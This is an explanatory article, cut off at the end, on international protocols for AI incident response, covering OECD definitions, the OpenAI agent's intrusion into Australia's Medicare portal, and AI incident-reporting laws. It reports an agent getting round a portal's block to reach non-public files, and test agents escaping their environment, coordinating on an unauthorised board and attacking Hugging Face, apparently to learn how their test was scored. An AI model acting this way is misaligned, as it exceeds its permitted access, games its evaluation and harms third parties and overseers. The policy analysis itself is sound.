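# International protocols for responding to incidents involving advanced AI systems

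## What an international incident-response protocol is

An international incident-response protocol for AI is a set of arrangements, agreed in advance by governments and companies, for who tells whom, how fast, and what they do together when an advanced AI system causes or threatens harm across borders. An advanced AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, or an agent built on one (a program that uses the model to carry out tasks by itself). Its developer is the company or body that trains it and controls its release. Governments have long had such arrangements for nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks. They had none in force for AI as of 4 December 2026, though several were under discussion and the United States and China had agreed in principle to set one up between themselves.

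### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The usual starting point is a pair of definitions from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024). An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm can be injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not yet done so. A near miss, where only chance or a safeguard prevented the harm, counts as a hazard.

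Suppose an AI agent gets into a hospital's network. If staff find it before it has read or changed anything, the event is a hazard. If it sends a command to switch off the ventilators and a safety lock blocks the command, the event is a near miss. If it copies patient files, the event is probably already an incident, even though no patient has been physically harmed, because privacy law protects those files.

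The same paper defines two more severe categories of incident. A serious AI incident involves a death, serious harm to health, property or rights, or a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources. Because the infrastructure test requires irreversible disruption, a two-day blackout that engineers then repair would not meet it, though the blackout might qualify under another heading if somebody died. A protocol that used this definition as its trigger could leave out events that most governments would want to hear about within the hour.

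Deciding which hazards to cover is similarly difficult. A protocol that covers only incidents starts too late, because the best time to stop a runaway agent is before it has harmed anyone. A protocol that covers every hazard would overwhelm officials with messages, because many events could plausibly lead to harm. The OECD lets each jurisdiction decide which events to cover. *Name it to tame it*, an OECD explainer on the definitions, presents this flexibility as a strength because regulators still share reference points. The arrangement works well enough for domestic oversight, but internationally it means that one government can record an event as a minor hazard when its neighbour would treat it as an emergency.

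### Reporting and response

Incident reporting serves learning and oversight. After an event, the developer or operator sends a regulator an account of what went wrong. Incident response takes place during the event, when people assess and contain it, help those affected and tell the public. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, makes the same distinction, writing that "reporting is not response". It counts three jurisdictions with laws on AI incident reporting (California, New York and the EU) and points out that no US federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

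Incident reporting and incident response have different requirements. An incident report should be complete and accurate, and it can wait while somebody checks the logs. A responder needs a message within minutes or hours, even if half of it is wrong, as long as it names the system involved and somebody to call. The recipients also differ, because a regulator that collects reports may lack both the staff to act overnight and the legal power to order a shutdown.

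Incident reporting and incident response overlap somewhat. The notification, a short first message that an incident has happened or is suspected, starts the response and also begins the record for the later report. Responders who have never seen reports on earlier incidents will not know which signs to look for. A reporting law is therefore a useful foundation for a response protocol, but a state can have an excellent reporting law and still have no plan for responding when an incident happens.

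### Why borders matter

In a hypothetical incident, an AI agent disables part of a hospital network in state C. The agent's developer is in state A, and the servers that run it are in state B.

C's officials can see the damage, but they may not know that an AI system caused it. They can disconnect the hospital and care for the patients, but they cannot compel the developer or the data centre to act. The developer holds the records of what the agent did and can suspend the agent, but only A's government can readily order it to do so. The data centre's operator can see the machines and the traffic, and is subject to B's law. Each government therefore has only some of the facts and some of the powers. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) from the London policy institute Chatham House, observes that private companies control most of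 the relevant data on AI capabilities and failures. A's government may therefore have fewer facts than its position suggests.

An AI system built in one country, hosted in another and used worldwide also faces different legal rules in each, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. The developer may have to report an incident to its own country's regulator, but that duty does not by itself oblige that country to tell another country affected by the incident. In one real case, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on Australia's Medicare statistics portal, so the developer and the affected government were in different countries.

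Staying silent about an AI incident is also risky, because another country may mistake an accident for an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not deliberately attacking.

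State A can also do too much on its own. Biometric Update reports that in June 2026 a US government directive required the developer Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concern about a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. Whatever its merits, one government's order affected users in every country where the models were in use.

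Some cross-border incidents don't need diplomats. If the hospital in C knows which company to call, and the company answers and suspends the agent, the incident may be over in an hour. A protocol is for cases where C can't identify the system or the company won't cooperate.

### The eight steps of a response

Whatever its legal form, a protocol has to cover eight steps, and at each of them somebody has a decision to make.

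1. Detect: the developer, the server operator or the victim decides whether a strange event may involve an AI system at all.
2. Notify: whoever suspects an incident decides which contact points to tell (named offices, reachable at all hours, that send and receive such messages) and how soon.
3. Classify: the authorities that receive the message decide what kind of event it is and how serious, if possible on a severity scale that all of them share.
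4. Escalate: a national authority decides, by criteria settled beforehand, whether to pass the matter to the international level.
5. Contain: the developer, the server operator and the governments concerned decide what to suspend or disconnect, and who gives the order.
6. Assist: other states and companies decide what experts, tools or computing capacity to lend to a state that cannot cope alone, and on what terms.
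7. Inform the public: the governments and the developer decide who speaks, when, and how much to disclose while the facts are still uncertain.
8. Investigate: an inquiry that has access to the records decides what caused the event and what has to change, and its findings go into the incident report.

The steps are listed in a logical order, but they will not always happen in that order. An engineer who sees an agent copying itself to outside servers will cut its access first and classify the event afterwards. Officials may have to speak to the public as soon as rumours start. A workable protocol lets steps happen at the same time, and lets a government correct or withdraw a notification that it sent only on suspicion.

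Detection is probably harder for AI than for most other emergencies. In state C the first signs will often look like an ordinary outage or break-in, and only the developer's logs may show that an AI agent was at work. C then detects the effect while A detects the cause, and no one can connect them unless someone sends a message. Sending it early risks so many false alarms that officials stop reading them, but waiting for certainty uses up the hours when the incident is easiest to contain. The standard way to ease this trade-off is to separate the short notification from the fuller incident report, so that the notification can go out before anyone has to vouch for the report.

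Containment depends on technical means that must exist before the event. Wilkinson and colleagues list model shutdown protocols, circuit breakers (automatic cut-offs) and ways of distributing software fixes quickly. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which nine national leaders and nine companies signed on 9 November, developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down model operations "within their control". This does not cover copies outside their control. Anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it on other machines, where the developer cannot shut it down. Suspending the original service then achieves little, and containment falls to whoever defends the networks under attack. The extreme case is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and regaining control is difficult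 or impossible.

Assistance matters in a disaster as the OECD defines it, because a society that has exhausted its own resources needs help from others. In a flood or an earthquake, other governments can supply most of what is missing. In an incident involving an advanced AI system, the scarcest help is likely to be knowledge of how that model behaves, and the people who have it mostly work for the developer. Under a protocol that binds only states, requests for their help would have to go through the government of A.

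### The OECD, the G7 and the G20

Much of the diplomacy on AI incidents has gone through three bodies whose names say little about what they can do.

| | OECD | G7 | G20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 38 countries | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States; the EU also takes part | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union |
| United States | Member | Member | Member |
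| China and India | Partners, not members | Not members | Members |
| Who runs it | A permanent secretariat in Paris | A presidency that rotates yearly (France in 2026) | A presidency that rotates yearly (the United States in 2026, the United Kingdom in 2027) |
| How it decides | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus |
| Legal force | Some acts bind members | None | None |

The OECD is the only one of the three with a founding treaty and a permanent staff. Ambassadors from its member countries sit on its governing Council, and the EU takes part in its work, according to the OECD's *Members and partners*. The Council can adopt two main kinds of act: Decisions, which legally bind all members except those that abstain, and Recommendations, which carry only political weight. The OECD's principles on AI are a Recommendation. The Council works by consensus, which it needs even to open membership talks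 with a new country, according to Business at OECD's *OECD Enlargement*. In theory, the OECD could oblige its members to notify one another of AI incidents. But it could not impose that duty on companies or punish a member that stayed silent, and it could not bind China or India, which the Bulgarian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Diplomatic missions* lists among the OECD's "key partners".

The G7 and the G20 are series of meetings with no treaty or permanent secretariat. The country that holds the presidency sets the agenda and hosts the leaders' summit. The meetings produce declarations, and each government decides whether to carry them out under its own law. This arrangement lets the groups start initiatives quickly but makes them hard to sustain, because the country that presides next year may have other interests. Neither group could staff a contact point around the clock without creating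 or borrowing a separate body. The G20 has created a separate body before, setting up the Financial Stability Board after the 2008 crisis to monitor the world's financial system.

The G7's seven allied governments can agree on a text faster than the G20 can, but a G7 protocol would leave out China, the main rival to the United States in AI. The G20 includes both countries, but it works by consensus, so either can block an agreement. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a G20 "pact" on AI safety during his country's presidency and will need both American and Chinese approval to get it, according to the Politico analysis relayed in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. Wilkinson and colleagues write that the OECD, the G20, the UN and other bodies have not delivered substantial progress on global AI governance, and they judge none of them well suited yet to managing a global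 AI crisis.

### What was in force on 4 December 2026

There is no public evidence that an AI-specific international response protocol was in force on that date. Older agreements would cover some consequences of an AI incident. For example, states must notify the World Health Organization of a serious disease outbreak, whatever its cause. These agreements apply according to the kind of harm, and none requires a government to report that an AI system caused it.

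The nearest thing to an exception was the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to set up in September, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reported that the channel was not yet operational in mid-November and that the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, singled out one result of the meeting, an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. As of 4 December, there was no announcement on record that the channel had opened.

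The other candidates were further from being a protocol. The Paris Declaration calls rapid alert systems "essential", but on cooperation between states its signatories agree only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", and the United States, China and India did not sign. Canada has proposed a technology stability board modelled on the Financial Stability Board, and one of its tasks would be to help countries report safety incidents, according to Scripps News' *Canada confirms government data stolen in cyberattack*. When reporters asked Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 3 December whether the board would definitely be created, he replied, "We're working with our allies," according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

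## The OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026 an agent run by the US company OpenAI broke into a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The harm was slight, but the prime minister's office didn't hear of it for three months. In November the government gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the intrusion, which made public much of what happened in those months.

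### What the agent reached

OpenAI had set the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. The agent lacked the safeguards typical of public models, according to *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Information Age, about the tabled messages. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent found a way around the block and retrieved non-public material as well as public statistics.

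OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or login credentials, deleted any data, or kept a way back in. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* supports this finding, reporting that the portal gives researchers aggregate figures and holds no individual private or financial data.

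The government also played down the direct harm. Information Age reported that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" when the news came out. In November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still described the direct implications as minor, but added that a similar event elsewhere could be more serious.

Accounts of the agent's other targets differ. Albanese named three more bodies whose websites it may have visited, which were the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and the Victorian health department. Marles said these visits appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. But according to the account based on the tabled messages, the agent turned to Medicare only after it tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the Institute of Health and Welfare. If that is right, the Institute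 had a near miss in the OECD's sense on the same morning, and Marles's description was too generous.

### From the intrusion to the announcement

Most reports date the intrusion to 18 June. The tabled messages date it to around four or five in the morning of 19 June in Canberra, when it was still 18 June in California, so the two dates probably refer to the same event. The announcement also has two dates because Albanese spoke to reporters in New York on Wednesday 23 September, when it was already Thursday 24 September in Australia. The table uses Australian eastern time.

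| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Delay | Who had the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI, in logs that nobody had yet examined |
| Internal record to email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI's security team |
| Email to first reading | 10 to 11 September | 35.5 hours | Nobody in Australia, though the email was in an inbox |
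| First reading to the national cyber security centre | 11 to 15 September | 4 days | Services Australia |
| Cyber security centre to the prime minister's office | 15 to 19 September | 4 days | Technical staff in two agencies |
| Prime minister's office to the public | 19 to 24 September | 5 days | Ministers and their advisers |

The whole sequence took 97 days, and OpenAI sent its email on day 83. For most of that time, the Australian government could have learned of the intrusion only by detecting it itself, which it did not do. Albanese said the investigation would also examine why.

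OpenAI did not detect the intrusion when it happened either. It found the case in a retrospective review of what it called "misaligned model activity", which it began after its agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, in July. The review covered billions of test and training runs, so 54 days may not be slow for a search of that size. But the delay means that OpenAI had no working system to alert it when an agent broke into a government server. The messages show only that OpenAI had documented the case by 12 August, so it may have found the case earlier, and the next delay may have been longer than 29 days.

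OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", as ITPro reported. That is a reasonable explanation for a late incident report but a weak one for a late notification, because a government can start checking its own server as soon as it knows which server to check. Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, about a week before the email, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The meeting was an easy opportunity to raise the incident, which OpenAI's security team had already had on record for about three weeks.

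OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 on a Thursday morning (9.42 on Wednesday morning in California) in a mailbox where Services Australia receives security tips from the public. The agency's staff checked that mailbox in a "daily sweep" and did not notice the email until 2.12 on Friday afternoon. Staff at the agency's round-the-clock cyber security operations centre could have acted on the email when it arrived, but it did not go to them.

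In OpenAI's defence, researchers normally report security flaws to that mailbox, and the email presented the matter as a "security vulnerability". But OpenAI was reporting both a server flaw, which is routine work for technicians, and an intrusion by a foreign company's AI agent, which ministers needed to know about. By sending both as an ordinary flaw report, the company more or less ensured that the agency would handle the intrusion as a routine flaw too.

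The technicians then followed the usual order of work. They began sorting the report on Friday, started checking on Monday whether the flaw was real, and confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September with help from specialists who test systems by attacking them. Services Australia told the Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the country's signals intelligence agency, the same day. An earlier audit by the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) had rated Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective". In November the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that AI had cut the time between detecting a flaw and exploiting it from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. The email had sat unread for more than three times that long.

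The cyber security centre heard the news before a minister did, and the minister heard before Albanese, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, which relays the BBC. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute were not told until nine days after the email. The institute's delay is striking because it is the government body that tests AI models and was probably the best able to ask OpenAI useful questions about the agent. Staff had no special channel for such a case. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* describes a government policy of handling major AI incidents under the general crisis framework.

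The last five days are easier to defend. Albanese raised the matter with Altman, officials were still working out which systems the agent had reached, and the government had to decide what to tell the public. The messages also show that staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. The government and OpenAI had not agreed beforehand who would announce it first.

OpenAI's 29-day delay is the clearest failure in this chain, because the company knew what had happened and needed nobody's permission to report it. Services Australia's handling comes next, though it added far less delay. Altman acknowledged problems with the company's protocols when Albanese spoke to him, and on 29 September OpenAI published an apology saying it should have handled its response better. On 6 October Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry into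 AI. Two days later Guardian Australia reported that OpenAI had used AI to help write the email to Services Australia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

### The rapid review and its 18 recommendations

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet opened a rapid review on the day of the announcement. Its *Terms of Reference* asked for advice on reporting duties and their thresholds, how agencies escalate AI incidents to one another, what AI companies must tell the government, and whether existing penalties are an effective deterrent. On 10 November, Albanese released 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. The government withheld the report itself, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

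Recommendation 3 addresses the delay by asking the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. Accepting it commits the government only to considering the idea. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations create no new duty and set no start date. Albanese's announcements went further. He promised a regulator that could impose significant penalties, and one of the six obligations under consideration for AI companies is to notify the government rapidly of incidents. The legislation is due in parliament in 2027. National AI standards, due by the end of 2026, are meant to set out how to report incidents, though Head Topics reports that the length of the notification deadline remains unclear.

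Recommendation 4 addresses companies' reasons for staying silent by asking the government to explore protections for developers and others who promptly report incidents and near misses, modelled on existing "Limited Use" protections. These are probably the ones in the Australian Government's *Cyber Security Act 2024* (2024). The law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2025) explains that the Act limits how the National Cyber Security Coordinator may use or share information that an organisation volunteers about a cyber incident. The Act also has rules on whether such information is admissible in court, and nobody can compel the Coordinator to testify. One of its headings refers to information given by an "impacted entity". That term fits the victim of an attack better than a developer whose own agent was the intruder, so the government would probably have to write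 a new protection.

Under recommendation 8, the Attorney-General's Department is to consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches of the rules, a new "failure to prevent" offence, or both. A developer would commit the offence if its model behaved harmfully and the developer had not taken "reasonable steps" to prevent this. Australian law already prohibits computer intrusion, but such offences usually depend on intent, and OpenAI says it did not intend the intrusion. The proposed offence would avoid this difficulty because it would depend on what precautions the company took.

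Whether OpenAI broke the law remains untested. Head Topics reports that the agent broke no existing law, and that the federal police told a parliamentary inquiry they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had technically done nothing illegal.

Recommendations 4 and 8 are in tension. A company that notifies early may be giving prosecutors the first evidence that its precautions were inadequate, so its lawyers will advise it to investigate before notifying anyone. OpenAI gave roughly that explanation for its 29-day delay. If the protection for companies that notify is too narrow, the threat of prosecution could lengthen such delays, but if it is too broad, a prompt email would excuse a reckless company. One workable compromise would be to make the notification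 itself inadmissible in court while leaving investigators free to obtain the same facts from the company's logs. The government has not yet said how broad the protection will be.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, wants the people who run AI companies to face criminal liability because he thinks the companies are too wealthy for fines to deter them. Head Topics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters* raises the concern that the prospect of prison would discourage executives from building data centres in Australia, which the government wants them to do. It also predicts that reform will be slow because two ministries and the federal police have to coordinate it.

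The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers and publishes Information Age, asked who would test the models and investigate serious incidents, and how anyone would know they were competent. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, wants to catch the problem earlier. She told Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, that tests should examine an agent's methods as well as whether it completes its task. That criticism fits this case well, since the problem was the method the agent used to carry out a harmless task.

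According to *أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بعد اختراق حكومي*, from the Saudi outlet Okaz, OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament in October that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that reporting is currently voluntary. Their support commits them to little until the government specifies a deadline and a penalty.

The recommendations quoted in press coverage deal with Australian agencies and AI companies. None of them would have Australia notify other governments or ask them to notify it. The terms of reference did mention Australia's part in "a global approach to common standards for safety incident reporting", and in September Australia joined more than 20 other countries in calling for control of the most advanced AI models. On its own, a national law might have alerted the Australian government sooner,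 but it would not have warned other countries.

### The Hugging Face breach

By contrast, the victim knew first in the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in an OpenAI cyber security test got out of their test environment and broke into the platform's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July but could not say whose agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company discovered that its own agents were probably responsible on 20 July, four days after the disclosure, and moved to contain them that day.

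Those four days matter because Hugging Face could defend its own servers, but only OpenAI could stop the agents at the source, and it had no reason to do so until it knew they were involved. The evidence was inside OpenAI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. A victim could hardly have guessed that motive from its own server logs, where such an attack would probably look like the work of criminals or a hostile state.

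OpenAI and METR published these reports on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI had made the connection. That interval was acceptable because the public already knew the essential facts and the reports were meant to explain them. The date reflects less well on OpenAI in light of the Medicare case. By then, its security team had had the Medicare breach on record for at least two weeks, and Services Australia did not receive an email about it for another 15 days.

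### What a contact point could have changed

If an international directory had listed an Australian contact point in September, staffed around the clock, and OpenAI had used it, someone would have read the message on 10 September. They could have told the cyber security centre, the AI Safety Institute and the prime minister's office within hours. The prime minister's office heard of the intrusion 92 days after it happened, and this would have shortened that delay by up to nine days.

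Saving more time would also have required a deadline. If developers had been required to give notice within three days of discovering an incident, OpenAI's notification would have been due by 15 August, 26 days before it sent its email. Together, the directory and the deadline would have saved about 35 days. The other 57 days consist of the 54 that OpenAI took to find the intrusion, which neither measure would have shortened, and the three that the deadline would still have allowed.

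A national contact point could have helped as much, provided that OpenAI knew about it. But an international directory would let a developer with users in nearly every country find the right office in any of them, including countries it has never dealt with. It would also let governments compare cases. ITPro reported that OpenAI had disclosed six other instances of misbehaving agents a week before ITPro's article on the Medicare breach. Services Australia could tell from the email it received that it had a faulty server, but not whether other governments had received similar emails that month.

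The directory would do harm if it required messages to go through diplomats. Routing OpenAI's notification through Washington to Canberra would have added a stage to a chain that already had too many. It would be better for the developer to notify the affected state directly and copy in its own government.

In the Hugging Face case, the platform knew when the attack took place and which of its systems the agents had entered. It could have sent those details to a contact point, which could have asked each major developer to search its logs for matching activity. Developers might have answered such a narrow request within hours, which might have saved several days. This estimate is uncertain because OpenAI still took four days after a public disclosure. The request would work only if developers had a duty to search and reply, and if their logs recorded what their agents did outside the test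 environment.

Both companies operate in the United States, so an American contact point might have been enough for Hugging Face. A victim in another country would probably have needed an international one.

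## Who must report an AI incident today

California, New York, the EU and China all require companies to report some incidents that an AI system could cause. Inside the EU, these reports cross borders automatically. Elsewhere, no rule appears to require the office that receives a report to tell another country, so an international protocol could not rely on these rules to alert an affected government.

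### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act contains two duties to report a "serious incident". One covers high-risk systems, which the Act identifies mainly by use, such as screening job applicants. The other covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the largest and most capable models. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

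The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider of a high-risk system (roughly, its developer) to report an incident to the authority of the member state where it occurred. The provider must report as soon as it finds a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first, which works much like a notification.

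AI incidents often have no obvious location. The European Commission issued draft guidance on 26 September 2025 (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, 2025). Under it, if an incident's location is unknown, the provider would rely on the business location of the organisation using the system (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked 30*).

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. But the EU has since postponed its main rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duty may therefore have little practical effect before then.

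Providers of the most capable models have had to report serious incidents since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. They must report "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. A voluntary Code of Practice sets the deadlines. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) lists two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cyber security breach. The longest limit is 15 days, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. The company then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Companies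 that have not signed the Code must show another way that they comply with the Act.

California's law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Any of these events qualifies:

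- Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- Loss of control of the model causes death or bodily injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

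New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same four triggers. Under the final text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), a developer must report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15 days and a duty that covered only confirmed incidents, but legislators negotiated the stricter version, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The reasonable-belief test matters more than the shorter deadline, because a developer that can wait for confirmation largely decides when the reporting period begins.

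China spreads its rules over several documents. Zhang and colleagues describe guidelines for responding to emergencies in generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and follow the four phases of Chinese emergency law (prevention, monitoring, response and recovery). They are not binding, but Article 14 of the 2023 rules on generative AI imposes a narrower duty that is. According to the Future of Life Institute, it requires providers to remove unlawful AI-generated content, correct the model where necessary, and report the matter to the authorities. Separate measures on reporting cyber security incidents, in force since November 2025, apply to whoever runs the affected network. For the more serious incidents, operators of critical infrastructure must report within one hour and most other operators within four.

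| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: most capable models | California | New York (from 2027) | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any of the four serious harms | The same harms; the Code adds serious cyber security breaches | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or deception of the developer | Same as California | Unlawful content; damage to networks |
| Who reports | Provider | Provider | Developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations | Same as California | AI service provider; network operator |
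| To which office | Authority of the member state where it occurred | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Cyberspace regulator and other competent authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Prompt for content; 1 to 4 hours for most serious network incidents |
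| Internal testing | No, only systems on the market | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Not under the generative AI rules, which cover public services |
| Near misses | No | Mostly no | Only deception of the developer | Only deception of the developer | No clear duty |

Most of these rules require a report only after somebody has suffered harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré et al., 2026) criticises the EU and California on this point. A developer may know that its model's weights have been stolen but be unable to see what the thief does with them, so it cannot confirm the harm that would trigger a report. California's reporting duty is even narrower than the paper suggests. The paper cites a definition from the law's whistleblower provisions, which also covers stolen weights that lead to property damage, but the definition that governs reporting requires death or bodily injury.

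OpenAI therefore probably had no duty to report the Medicare intrusion to California. Nobody was hurt, and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI. The Hugging Face attack is less clear, because the agents left their test environment and used a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Whether this counts as deception under the law is debatable.

California and New York may still learn of some near misses later. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send each state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries could help with oversight, but the process is much too slow for responding to an incident.

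### Whether the receiving office must tell another country

In the EU, a national authority that learns of a serious incident involving a high-risk system must immediately notify the Commission. The provider must also report directly to the authority in the country where the harm occurred, so if a German company's system injures someone in Portugal, the Portuguese authority doesn't have to wait for Germany to pass the report on. An international protocol could copy this arrangement.

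Sharing confidential information with countries outside the EU is optional. Under Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78*, the Commission and member states "may exchange" it with a foreign regulator where this is necessary and consistent with international and trade agreements. They must also have a confidentiality arrangement with that country that guarantees adequate protection. The European Commission's *Recital 167* lists trade secrets, security interests and criminal proceedings among the things that confidentiality protects. A full incident report would probably contain information about at least one of these.

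Article 78 of the EU AI Act might still allow a short notification, because it leaves intact the authorities' existing rights and duties to issue warnings, including across borders. The Commission could probably tell a foreign government which of its systems was affected and whom to call, while withholding the details of the model. But this is an interpretation of the text, and officials facing an unfamiliar incident might decide it is safer to say nothing.

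California's law allows the Office of Emergency Services or the Attorney General to share reports with the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The law doesn't list foreign governments. It doesn't expressly forbid sharing reports with them either, but an official would have to find the authority to do so elsewhere. The obvious route is through the federal government, which has no duty under this law to pass anything on. Before sharing a report with anyone, the state must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cyber security and national security. Reports are also exempt from California's public records law, so a foreign embassy could not obtain one by filing a request.

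New York gives its office more freedom to share reports. The office may send them to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, taking into account how severe the incident is, whether the risk continues and whether agencies need to coordinate. The bill does not define a governmental entity, so a foreign ministry might qualify. The bill also exempts any report that the office passes on from disclosure under New York's freedom of information law. That exemption would protect a report held by a state agency but have no effect in another country, which suggests that legislators were thinking of American recipients. Even if foreign governments do qualify, the office doesn't have to notify them.

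Under the Chinese rules, reports go to Chinese authorities. None of the rules appears to require those authorities to inform another government, and it is unclear how far officials may do so on their own initiative.

The American obstacles would be fairly easy to remove. California could add foreign governments to its list, and New York could define its term by regulation. If the federal government objected to state offices dealing directly with other countries, the states could require those offices to send urgent reports to a federal contact point instead. The states would also need to change their reporting forms. Both laws require the form to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, but not which countries are affected.

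### An agent in a Brazilian system

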